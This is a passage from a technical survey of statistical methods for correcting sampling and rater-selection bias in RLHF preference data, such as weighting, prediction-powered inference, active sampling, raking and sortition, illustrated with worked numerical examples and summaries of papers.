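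Solon and colleagues say that whether to weight depends on the purpose, and that weights are needed to describe a population from an unrepresentative sample. A long-running American income survey deliberately over-sampled poor households, so the 1967 poverty rate in its raw data was 26%. The weighted figure was 12%, close to the official 13%. Weights are also necessary when selection depends on the outcome even after accounting for the model's inputs. They advise reporting both the weighted and unweighted fits in any case, because a large gap between them suggests a problem with the model or the sampling. Bollen, Biemer and colleagues (2016), in *Are Survey Weights Needed?*, observe that researchers rarely test for such differences and often follow the habits of their field.

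Solon and colleagues also warn against reading a weighted coefficient as the population's average preference. Suppose raters don't care about length on everyday prompts, while on medical prompts each unit of extra length is worth 1. With medical prompts at 10% of use, the average value of length is 0.1. But suppose the length differences between responses are three times as spread out on medical prompts. A linear regression gives each group influence in proportion to its share times the variance of the feature, so even with perfect weights the fitted coefficient is

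$$\frac{0.1 \times 9}{0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.5.$$

The weights worked as intended, since 0.5 is the best single coefficient for the whole pool. A developer who wants the average of the two preferences has to estimate each preference separately.

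## Combining weights with predictions

Weighting uses nothing about the unlabelled comparisons except how likely each was to be picked. A developer can usually also predict how raters would have answered them, by cheaply running an AI judge or the current reward model on the whole pool. These predictions are too biased to replace human labels, but they can make a weighted estimate more precise without biasing it.

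### Predict everything, then add back the errors

Let $y_i$ be 1 if the cautious response would win comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $f_i$ be a prediction of $y_i$. Survey statisticians' difference estimator averages the predictions over the whole pool and then adds the inverse-probability-weighted errors on the labelled comparisons:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i - f_i}{\alpha_i}.$$

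The second term is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average prediction error. Over repeated draws, it averages to the mean of $y$ minus the mean of $f$. Adding the first term cancels the mean of $f$ and leaves the mean of $y$.

In an example pool of four comparisons, the cautious response wins A, C and D, so its true share of wins is 0.75. The developer can label only one comparison. For A to D, in order, a good judge predicts 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and a bad one predicts 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The table gives the estimate for each possible draw.

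| Comparison drawn | Chance | No predictions | Good judge | Bad judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.26 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.50 | 1.20 | 2.55 |
| D | 0.1 | 2.50 | 0.95 | 2.55 |
| Expected value | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.92 | 0.19 | 1.03 |

All three estimators are unbiased. The good judge cuts the standard deviation by almost 80%, because the large weights on C and D multiply small errors instead of whole labels. The bad judge makes the estimate slightly noisier than using no judge.

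The proof treats the predictions as fixed before the draw. If the developer trained the judge on the same labels, the judge could memorise them, which would shrink the measured errors to zero and eliminate the correction. The usual precaution is cross-fitting, which splits the labels into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others.

The same estimator has several names. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces it to survey work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. Researchers who study missing data and causal inference call it augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). Machine learning researchers have called it prediction-powered inference (PPI) since 2023, at first when labels were drawn uniformly at random.

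Later versions multiply the predictions by a number $\lambda$ in both terms. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and a suitable choice guarantees a variance no higher than that of the labels alone. This scaling matters when the judge is mediocre. Suppose raters and a judge that answers yes or no each split evenly overall, and they agree on 70% of comparisons. The errors are then $+1$ or $-1$ on 30% of comparisons, so the full correction ($\lambda = 1$) has a variance of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the judge. Setting $\lambda = 0.4$ lowers the variance modestly, to 0.21. With a judge that agrees 90% of the time, $\lambda = 0.8$ lowers it to 0.09, so 1,000 random labels give about the same precision as 2,800 without the judge.

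Statisticians also call the estimator doubly robust, because it works if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. In the caution example, suppose the developer has lost the inclusion probabilities and weights the 500 everyday and 500 medical labels equally. If the predictions are exactly 0.3 for everyday prompts and 0.8 for medical ones, the errors average zero within each group and the estimate is still the correct 0.35. If the prediction is 0.5 for every prompt, the estimate averages 0.35 with the right weights but 0.55 with equal weights. A developer who recorded the probabilities can therefore avoid bias even with inaccurate predictions, though accurate ones make the estimate more precise.

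### Labelling where the predictions are worst

If predictions carry part of the load, labels should go where the predictions are likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, worked out how. Each comparison gets a label independently with probability $\alpha_i$, and for a pool drawn at random from the target the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[(y-f)^2\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\right]\right).$$

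The budget fixes the average of $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ slightly for comparisons whose typical (root mean square) error is $e$ lowers the variance in proportion to $e^2/\alpha^2$. At the best allocation, this reduction is the same for all comparisons, so $\alpha$ should be proportional to $e$. This is Neyman allocation again, with prediction errors in place of the spread of the labels.

Nobody knows the errors in advance, so a score $u$ stands in for them. For numerical labels, Zrnic and Candès train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error. For yes-or-no labels they use $u = 2\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, and they sample in proportion to $u$. They report needing over 80% fewer labels than methods that use no predictions.

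For preference labels, that second score is steeper than is optimal under the variance formula. If $f$ is the judge's most likely answer and $p$ is accurate, the judge is wrong with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. This probability is the mean squared error, so the typical error is its square root. Sampling in proportion to the mean squared error gives the same variance as uniform sampling, as long as no sampling probability is capped at 1.

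In this example, a judge is unsure about half the pool ($p = 0.5$) and 99% sure about the other half, and the developer can label a tenth of the comparisons. The table shows how many uniformly drawn labels, used with the same predictions, would match 1,000 labels under each rule. The last column shows the numbers if the judge is overconfident and errs on 20% of the comparisons it is sure about.

| Sampling rule | Chance of a label, unsure half | Chance of a label, sure half | Calibrated judge | Overconfident judge |
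|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to $u$ | 19.6% | 0.4% | 1,000 | 130 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{u}$ | 17.5% | 2.5% | 1,570 | 640 |
| Halfway between the first two | 14.8% | 5.2% | 1,430 | 970 |

The linear rule gains nothing when the judge's uncertainty is well calibrated and loses 87% of the effective sample when it is miscalibrated. Zrnic and Candès did find clear gains over uniform sampling on real data, where scores are not perfectly calibrated. They also suggested mixing their rule with uniform sampling, which recovers most of the available benefit in this example.

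### Protecting against a bad uncertainty score

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew post-election survey, using a model trained on too little data to produce reliable uncertainty scores. Over 500 trials, active sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling and a much larger spread, because some sampling probabilities were extreme. The poor scores made the estimates less precise but did not bias them, and the confidence intervals still contained the true rate about 90% of the time, as intended.

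Li and colleagues choose the mixture from data. They estimate the squared error $\hat e^2$ for every item, from past labels or an initial batch, and search for the mixture that minimises the average of $\hat e^2/\alpha$. In the example above, the best mixture gives uniform sampling a weight of 22% if the judge is calibrated, for an effective sample size of 1,570, and 77% if it is overconfident, for an effective sample size of 1,050. They prove that, with enough data to locate the best mixture, the result is never worse than either sampling rule alone. Because the error estimates may also be wrong, they add a safeguard that picks the mixture with the best worst case over all errors within a set distance of the estimates. On the Pew data, this beat both uniform and active sampling.

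*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) drops the assumption that the labelling probability rises linearly with uncertainty. Its method, OPAL, fits a smooth curve that maps uncertainty to labelling probability, choosing the curve that minimises the estimated variance within the budget. The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best curve. OPAL could therefore find a square-root shape without being given one. Ma and Candès tested it on chest X-rays, estimating how much higher the odds of an enlarged heart are for patients above 40 than for younger ones. With labels for 10 to 20% of the images, OPAL's effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels, larger than under either the linear rule or uniform sampling.

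OPAL also fits the sampling probabilities to the quantity being estimated, since no single set is best for every quantity a developer might want. To estimate the average preference across all use, Neyman allocation put 91% of the labels on everyday prompts. The difference between the two caution coefficients, $b_M - b_E = 2.23$, is a log odds ratio. To estimate it, the formula in OPAL puts 53% of the labels on medical prompts if predictions don't help within either group.

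*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to U-statistics, which are averages over pairs or larger groups of items, such as the average difference between two people's incomes, a measure of income inequality. A pair contributes a correction only if both items are labeled, so its weight is the product of two inverse probabilities. If each item had a 10% chance of being labeled, the pair gets a weight of 100. To control these weights, the method divides by their sum, as the Hájek estimator does, and draws 30% of the labels uniformly. For income inequality, it needed about 60% fewer labels than an estimate made without predictions. For a blood measure in surgical patients and the political ordering of news articles, it needed about 20% fewer labels than an estimate made without predictions, and only about 10% fewer than uniform sampling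 with the same predictions.

Wang and colleagues apply the same correction to training losses, including a logistic ranking loss with the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. However, in their setting each item has its own label, such as a rating, and the algorithm forms the pairs afterwards. When a rater compares two responses directly, the label belongs to the comparison, so the correction needs only one probability.

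### Scores for a fixed list of models

The first full application to adaptively chosen preference labels is the prompt-routing method of Roy and colleagues. Their target scores rest on pair weights fixed in advance, and they estimate those scores from actively selected labels in five steps:

1. Start with randomly chosen pairs of models, to get rough estimates.
2. Estimate $\hat m^{ab}(x)$, the probability that a rater prefers model $a$ to model $b$ on prompt $x$, from all labels so far. Keep it between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$.
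3. Take the next prompt as it comes, and draw a pair with probability $w^{ab}$ proportional to $\hat m^{ab}(1-\hat m^{ab})$, the estimated variance of the label. A rater answers, and the process returns to step 2.
4. When the budget is spent, convert the win probabilities estimated at each round into scores, and correct them with that round's label.
5. For each kind of prompt, recommend the model with the highest average corrected score.

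The correction in step 4 takes the prediction error on the labelled pair, divides it by the probability of having drawn that pair, and multiplies it by the rate at which each score responds to that pair's win probability. Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and the current estimates are all 0.5. Measured from the average of the three, A's score rises by 4/3 for each unit of increase in its probability of beating B. If the rule draws A against B a third of the time, the correction to A's score is

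$$\frac{4}{3}\times\frac{1-0.5}{1/3} = +2$$

when A wins and $-2$ when B wins. If 60% of raters actually prefer A, these corrections average $\tfrac13(0.6\times 2 - 0.4\times 2) = 0.13$ per round, which is very nearly what A's score should be. Had the rule drawn the pair 80% of the time, each correction would have been 0.83 in size and the average per round would again have been 0.13. Oversampling the pair makes its contribution steadier but no larger.

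The match is only approximate because scores are a nonlinear function of probabilities. The correction removes the part of the error proportional to the error in $\hat m$, but leaves a part proportional to the square of that error. Roy and colleagues therefore assume that $\hat m$ approaches the true probabilities faster than $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ labels, which flexible models can achieve under suitable conditions. They also assume that, given the prompt and earlier labels, selection doesn't depend on the answer, and that no true win probability is too close to 0 or 1. The limits on $\hat m$ also keep the sampling probabilities from becoming too small. With $\delta = 0.05$, no pair's probability falls below 19% of its uniform share.

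They prove that the expected loss from recommending the wrong model shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof doesn't establish an advantage over uniform sampling. If every pair influences the scores equally, the variance of the correction depends on the sum of $m(1-m)/w$ over pairs, and sampling in proportion to $m(1-m)$ gives the same sum as uniform sampling. Sampling in proportion to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$ would give a lower variance here as well.

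In simulations of 1,000 rounds, adaptive sampling usually beat uniform sampling when both used the same estimator, but entropy and Thompson-sampling rules sometimes did worse than uniform sampling. Under the strongest misspecification, many of the procedures performed similarly.

Results on archived human and AI judgments varied more. On MT-Bench, which compares six models on eight kinds of question, the adaptive policy agreed with nearly 80% of judgments after 100 rounds, while the uniform policy did barely better than chance. The adaptive policy also had a substantial advantage on about 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On a newer Arena dataset, restricted to five leading models, neither policy did much better than chance after 300 rounds. Roy and colleagues suggest that strong models now win about equally often within each broad category. When every win probability is near 0.5, the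 adaptive policy becomes almost uniform.

The MT-Bench gap is much larger than expected from the variance argument, and the experiments are a weak test of the correction. Because some pairs had no labels, these runs estimated $\hat m$ with a Bradley–Terry model, which can't converge on the true probabilities if preferences are circular. The replay also discarded any draw for which the archive had no answer, so where pairs were missing, the recorded sampling probabilities differed from the actual ones.

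Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, use the same kind of correction to put confidence intervals on a leaderboard. They let the analyst define the score, for example as an average win rate or a Bradley–Terry score. Their Bradley–Terry score averages log-odds, whereas Roy and colleagues match win probabilities. The two methods agree when the Bradley–Terry model is true. They differ in Xing's limited-attention example, where matching win probabilities gives the three responses scores of 0.98, 1.11 and 0, and averaging log-odds gives 1.07, 1.33 and 0.

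Their simulations use the same predictions with and without the correction to isolate its effect. The table shows results for 1,000 simulated prompts, averaged over 100 runs. The intervals were meant to contain the true scores 95% of the time.

| Score | Error, predictions only | Error, corrected | Coverage, predictions only | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
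| Bradley–Terry | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

Choosing which labels to buy mattered far less. Frauen and colleagues derive a selection rule that multiplies a label's standard deviation by its influence on the scores and divides by the square root of its cost. Compared with random collection, the rule lowered squared error by 8% for average win rates, 4% for Bradley–Terry scores and 15% for rank centrality, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped in all three cases. The researchers warn that very small selection probabilities make the estimates unstable, and that the correction can't remove bias if selection depends on the missing answers.

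### Training a full reward network

All of these methods estimate an average, a few coefficients or one score per model. Li and colleagues say they aim to make inferences about parameters that are typically low-dimensional, not to predict. A reward network is trained to predict and has millions or billions of parameters.

Writing down the corrected loss is easy. Let $\Delta_i$ be the reward model's score gap between the first and second response in comparison $i$. The log loss for a label $y_i$ is $\log(1+e^{\Delta_i}) - y_i\Delta_i$. Since this is linear in the label, applying the difference estimator to the loss is the same as training on the whole pool with the artificial labels

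$$\tilde y_i = f_i + \frac{I_i}{\alpha_i}\,(y_i - f_i),$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if comparison $i$ has a human label. If the judge predicts 0.7 and the inclusion probability is 0.1, a human vote for the first response produces an artificial label of 3.7, and a vote for the second produces $-6.3$. Unlabelled comparisons keep the judge's 0.7. If 60% of people prefer the first response, the artificial labels average 0.6, as they should.

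These labels cause no difficulty for a model with two coefficients, because its fit depends only on averages over thousands of them. They do cause difficulty for a network flexible enough to fit individual comparisons, because with a label of 3.7 the loss falls without limit as the gap between the scores grows. Ordinary labels also favour ever larger gaps, but their gradient shrinks quickly. At a gap of 5, the gradient is 0.007 for an ordinary label of 1 and 2.7 for a label of 3.7. Training a full network this way therefore requires some way to limit the scores, such as a bound on the rewards, a strong penalty or early stopping. It also requires a judge that has no access to the human labels, and inclusion probabilities that are not too small.

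The guarantees from Zrnic and Candès cover convex losses, so they apply to training a linear layer on a frozen representation but not to training a network end to end. Even for the linear layer, they are large-sample results, and 10,000 labels is not a large sample for fitting 4,096 coefficients. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method that corrects the fitted coefficients instead of the loss. This would avoid the runaway labels, but it has no obvious equivalent for a neural network, because parameters from separate training runs can't sensibly be added or subtracted.

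The closest attempt at a full network is debiased DPO, from *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026). They compute the DPO loss on many AI-labelled comparisons. On a smaller human-labelled set, they compute it once with the AI's labels and once with the human labels, then subtract the weighted difference from the first loss. The weights account for the two sets containing responses from different language models. When the two labels for a comparison disagree, its term in the correction is linear in the score gap, so this loss can also fall without limit. The proofs rule that out by assuming bounded rewards.

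According to the error bound, mistakes in the weights do less harm when the judge agrees with people more often, and better agreement also reduces the number of human labels needed. But the bound assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the language model can represent the true reward. Under those conditions, the choice of comparisons would not bias a fit to human labels, so the theory covers the judge's bias but not the distortion from misspecification.

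The experiments covered film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with deliberately biased judges that agreed with the target labels 63 to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the data had target labels, which came from other AI models in place of people. In every experiment, the debiased methods beat training on the mixture of labels, a fairly easy baseline, and approached the results of training on clean labels. If a judge agrees with the target labels 63% of the time and its disagreements are split equally between the two directions, the noise in the correction's gradient is proportional to 0.37, compared with at most 0.25 for the target labels alone. A developer with a judge that poor might do better to discard its labels or scale them down with a $\lambda$ of about 0.26.

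Xia and colleagues also propose a method that turns training back into estimating an average. For any given language model, they estimate how often its responses would beat those of the original model, correct that single number with human labels, and adjust the model to increase the corrected estimate. The difficulty is now in the weights, which are products of ratios between the probabilities of whole responses. The practical algorithm clips these weights, which introduces some bias.

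Two earlier methods use other parts of the idea. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, train a language model with an objective that remains consistent if either the preference model or the model of how responses were generated is correct. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps a simple reward model but uses a more flexible preference model to reduce the variance of its fit. Neither method is designed for labels selected by an informativeness rule. Debiased DPO estimates its weights after the fact with a classifier. An obvious experiment would be to draw human labels with recorded, unequal probabilities, then train the same reward network once with the corrected loss and once with only the weighted human labels.

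## Correcting for which people give the labels

A developer who samples comparisons from a pool can record the probability of selecting each one. There is usually no such record for raters, because they sign up through a crowdwork platform or a data vendor, and nobody knows how likely a given adult was to join.

Whether a rater labels a comparison therefore depends on two probabilities: that the person signs up, and that they are then assigned the comparison. The developer knows at most the second. Once people have signed up, the developer can assign comparisons to them at random and weight each label by the inverse of its assignment probability. The weighted labels then represent the people who signed up. If those people are younger or more educated than the public, the weighting doesn't correct for that difference. The difference matters most on contested comparisons, which entropy rules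 select too often.

### Matching raters to a population

Survey researchers deal with volunteers by comparing them with a population whose make-up they know, for instance from a census. In post-stratification, they sort respondents into cells, such as age groups, and give everyone in a cell the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{cell's share of the population}}{\text{cell's share of the sample}}.$$

Suppose half of a country's adults are over 50, but only 20 of a developer's 100 raters are. Older raters get a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and younger ones $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. If older raters prefer the cautious response 60% of the time and younger raters 30%, the overall preference for the cautious response is 36% before weighting and 45% after. The weights have a design effect of 1.56, which doesn't account for each rater contributing many labels.

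The weighted figure is right only if the people who label in each cell resemble those who don't. Older people who do online piecework may be unusually comfortable with technology. Suppose they favour caution 45% of the time, while older people in general favour it 60% of the time. The raw share is then 33%, the weighted share is 37.5%, and the truth is still 45%. Post-stratification has removed less than half of the error, and the developer could not detect the rest from the labels. That would take answers from people who did not volunteer, perhaps obtained by paying a small random sample of the public to judge some of the same comparisons.

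Finer cells make the assumption more plausible, but some soon have no raters in them. Seven attributes with three categories each make 2,187 cells, more than the number of raters in most preference datasets. Population figures for such detailed combinations may not exist. Raking needs only the population totals for each attribute. It scales the weights to match the first attribute, then the second, and so on, repeating the cycle until all of them match at once. The table shows the same 100 raters raked to a population in which 50% are older and 35% have a degree.

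| | Younger, degree | Younger, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| After matching age | 31.3 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| After matching education | 19.4 | 27.9 | 15.6 | 37.1 |
| After repeating until both match | 20.4 | 29.6 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

Matching education shifts the age totals slightly (the share of younger people falls to 47%), so the cycle has to repeat. The ten older raters without degrees end up with weights of about 3.5 each.

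Raking takes the link between age and education from the raters. Among them, the odds of having a degree are 1.67 times as high for younger people as for older ones, and raking preserves that ratio in the last row of the table. If older graduates are actually 10% of the population, raking still assigns them 14.6%. This error does no harm when the effects of age and education on preferences add up, but it biases the result when, for example, older graduates have views that the separate effects of age and education don't explain.

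### Copying the labels of under-represented raters

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies post-stratification by editing the training data. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), computes the cell weights, multiplies them all by a constant so that the smallest is about 1, and rounds them to whole numbers. A label with a final weight of $w$ then appears $w$ times in the training set. In the example with two age groups, multiplying by 1.6 turns the weights into 1 and 4, so each older rater's label appears four times and contributes four times as much to the loss. Apart from the rounding, PAIR is therefore equivalent to weighting. It suits developers whose training code doesn't accept weights.

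They tested PAIR on 3,000 English tweets that many people had judged for offensive language and for hate speech. For each tweet, they took the share $p$ of 12 people who called it offensive and invented a population of two equally common types. Type A calls the tweet offensive with probability $p - \beta$ and type B with probability $p + \beta$, where $\beta$ ran from 0.05 to 0.30. They then simulated four pools of raters:

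| Pool | Labels per tweet from type A | Labels per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

A RoBERTa language model, trained five times on each pool, predicted the probability that people would find a tweet offensive. Calibration error was the average distance between that prediction and $p$. The error was larger with the unbalanced pools than with the representative pool, and it grew with $\beta$. With PAIR, it stayed close to the representative pool's error at every $\beta$.

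The F1 score, which measures how accurately the model sorts tweets into offensive and inoffensive, hardly differed between the pools. This is because the more unbalanced pool lowers the average label by $\beta/2$, or 0.10 when $\beta = 0.2$. A tweet that 70% of people find offensive then appears to offend 60%, which is still a majority.

The difference between 70% and 60% matters for a reward model even though the same response wins, because the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. At $\tau = 0.1$, the trained language model would give the preferred response about 58 times as often as the other, instead of about 4,800 times. A developer who checks only how often the reward model picks the right winner could miss a badly skewed pool of raters.

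PAIR did not help with hate speech, a label people had applied in only 16.7% of cases. The adjusted model did about as well as the ones from unbalanced pools, and for $\beta$ between 0.10 and 0.20, the representative pool produced the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. The design could have this effect because type A's probability can't go below zero. If 5% of people call a tweet hateful and $\beta = 0.2$, the two types have probabilities of 0 and 25%, so a representative pool averages 12.5%. The more unbalanced pool averages 6.3%, which happens to be closer to the original 5%.

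On tweets that 40 to 60% of people had flagged, where no probability is zero, PAIR improved calibration for hate speech too. But the simulation gives everyone of a type the same probabilities, so the volunteers necessarily resemble the rest of their cell. The experiment therefore shows that copying labels works when the assumption behind post-stratification holds, but not how often it holds for real raters.

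### A lottery over representative panels

Citizens' assemblies face the same problem, since the people who volunteer to serve differ from the public. Organisers often choose among the volunteers by sortition, a lottery with quotas for traits such as age and gender. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to the international PRISM dataset, which also records the raters' demographics.

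They aimed to match the adult population of the United States and set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a group that makes up 20% of adults could make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. Like raking, the quotas treat each attribute separately. The largest panel that met the quotas using PRISM's 1,394 usable raters had 145 members.

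Many panels satisfy the quotas, and the lottery assigns a probability to each. The algorithm, called leximin, first makes the smallest chance that any rater has of serving as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Let $\pi_i$ be rater $i$'s resulting chance of a seat, and $L_i$ the average DPO loss on that rater's comparisons. The hard scheme draws one panel $S$ of $k$ people, discards everyone else's labels, and minimises the average of $L_i$ over the panel. The soft scheme keeps all raters and weights each by $\pi_i$. Averaged over the lottery, the hard loss equals the soft loss:

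$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i L_i.$$

Survey weights divide by an inclusion probability, whereas the soft scheme multiplies by an inclusion probability. Both are correct because the probabilities describe different events. A survey weight uses the chance of getting into the data. People with a low chance are under-represented, so each must count for more. The soft scheme uses $\pi_i$, the chance that someone already in the data gets onto the representative panel. That chance is high for members of scarce groups because the panel needs most of them.

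If a panel of 20 were drawn from the same 100 raters, with ten seats for each age group, a younger rater's chance of selection would be $10/80 = 0.125$ and an older rater's would be $10/20 = 0.5$. The older rater's chance is four times the younger rater's, the same ratio as between their post-stratification weights, 2.5 and 0.625. A developer who weighted the 100 raters by dividing by these chances would give younger raters 94% of the total weight and make the imbalance worse. Dividing would be right only for a developer who had the panel's labels and wanted to describe the original pool of volunteers.

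An active selection rule can work with either scheme. The developer would divide each label's weight by the recorded probability of choosing the comparison and multiply it by the rater's panel probability.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with DPO. For comparison, they trained models on all PRISM labels without weights, and on the labels from a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States. They based the test on 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The table shows how many of the four other models each model beat on average.

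| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All raters, no weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The order is the same at every size, but the hard panel's lead is difficult to attribute to representativeness. The two schemes have the same expected loss, so if the mix of people explained the lead, the soft panel should have gained about as much. At 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel model beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of pairings, while the soft-panel model did so in only 52.0%.

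Repetition may be part of the explanation. Every model received 3,538 training updates, so the hard-panel model was trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times and the soft-panel model on each of its comparisons twice. Sana and colleagues noticed that the smaller datasets had changed the model's parameters more, and retrained with fewer updates to equalise the changes. The models ranked in the same order, with somewhat smaller gaps, but the hard-panel model had still been trained on each comparison about 12 times. They also drew only one panel, and their confidence intervals cover variation in the judge's rankings but not in who was drawn for the panel.

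Comparing the soft panel with the unweighted data is the cleaner test of weighting, and the soft panel's win rate has a 95% interval of 50.6 to 53.4%. But the soft scheme first gives raters equal influence and then applies $\pi_i$, while the unweighted fit gives more influence to people who supplied more comparisons. Either change could account for so small an effect.

The panel matched its quotas, but only 56 of its 145 members had taken part from the United States, and 27 were from Britain. The design therefore treats a 40-year-old British graduate as a substitute for an American one. This is a rather strong form of the assumption behind post-stratification, that people in the same demographic group would give similar labels.

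### Why a representative sample can still miss the average

Even if the weights work perfectly and the labels represent the whole population, the learned reward may not rank responses by the population's average satisfaction, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. Each type chooses according to its own Bradley–Terry scores:

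| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium is the worst option on average. But when people compare medium with long, type A picks long with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.95$, while types B and C each pick medium with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so medium wins 50.3% of the time overall. By symmetry, it also beats short 50.3% of the time, and short ties with long. Because the logistic curve flattens out, type A's strong preference moves its choice probability only 0.45 away from one half. The mild preferences of types B and C move theirs by 0.23 each, which together slightly outweighs type A's shift.

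A reward of 0.013 for medium and 0 for the other two reproduces all three probabilities exactly, so the model of the population's choices is correctly specified, and no selection rule or weighting of the pairs would change the fitted reward. At $\tau = 0.1$, if the three lengths started out equally likely, training on the average scores would produce a model that gives short summaries 28 times as often as medium ones, whereas training on the fitted reward would make medium summaries slightly more common than short ones.

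Usually a single set of scores can't fit the mixture of types, and then how often each response is sampled also matters. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types' scores for three responses average 4.5, 5 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves the first response ahead of the second. To see how common this is, they estimated the scores of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew surveys. Changing how often each option was sampled could have altered the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top choice for 9%.

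Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang show that no method can avoid such losses entirely. They measure the losses as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They let utilities run from 0 to 1. In their construction, a minority gets utility 1 from one special response and 0 from every other. The majority gets a small utility from every response except the special one. With the right group sizes, every comparison in the population splits 50/50.

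For instance, suppose a person choosing between the best and worst possible responses errs 1% of the time, and the majority's small utility is 0.1. Every comparison splits evenly when the minority is 19% of the population. The special response then has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08. If each person supplies one comparison, the data look the same whichever response is the special one, so even unlimited labels from a perfectly representative sample can't identify it. As the majority's utility shrinks, the ratio of these averages approaches 2.34. This is the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee at this error rate, and Nash learning achieves it.

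Ordinary RLHF has a much worse guarantee, but a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces much of the difference to how developers choose the responses that people compare. The paper studies RLHF with a limit on extreme rewards and finds that distortion becomes exponentially large only when the compared responses differ greatly from those the original language model produces. If the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Active selection of response pairs creates this kind of mismatch, so inverse-probability weights that restored the original model's mix might help. They would not help with the 19% minority, because the labels lack the necessary information.

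### Using more than anonymous labels

Shirali and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, tell which response has the highest average reward from anonymous comparisons, which don't record who gave which answer. They then ask how much developers would have to know about the raters to identify it.

Knowing only that the same person gave two particular labels already helps. From such linked labels, a developer can estimate how much the score gap $\Delta$ between two responses varies across people. Its average $\bar\Delta$ then relates to the observed choices by

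$$P(\text{first response preferred}) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. In a small simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise response that was not the best on average. Adding the second term moved it towards the two responses that were best on average.

If one rater of every type judges each comparison, the developer can recover the average reward exactly by keeping only the unanimous answers. With three types, all three raters prefer the first response with probability $\sigma(\Delta_A)\sigma(\Delta_B)\sigma(\Delta_C)$. Dividing this by the probability that they all prefer the second gives $e^{\Delta_A+\Delta_B+\Delta_C}$, which depends only on the sum of the gaps. For long against medium summaries, the gaps are 3, −1 and −1, so the raters agree only 9% of the time, and when they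 agree, they choose long 73% of the time.

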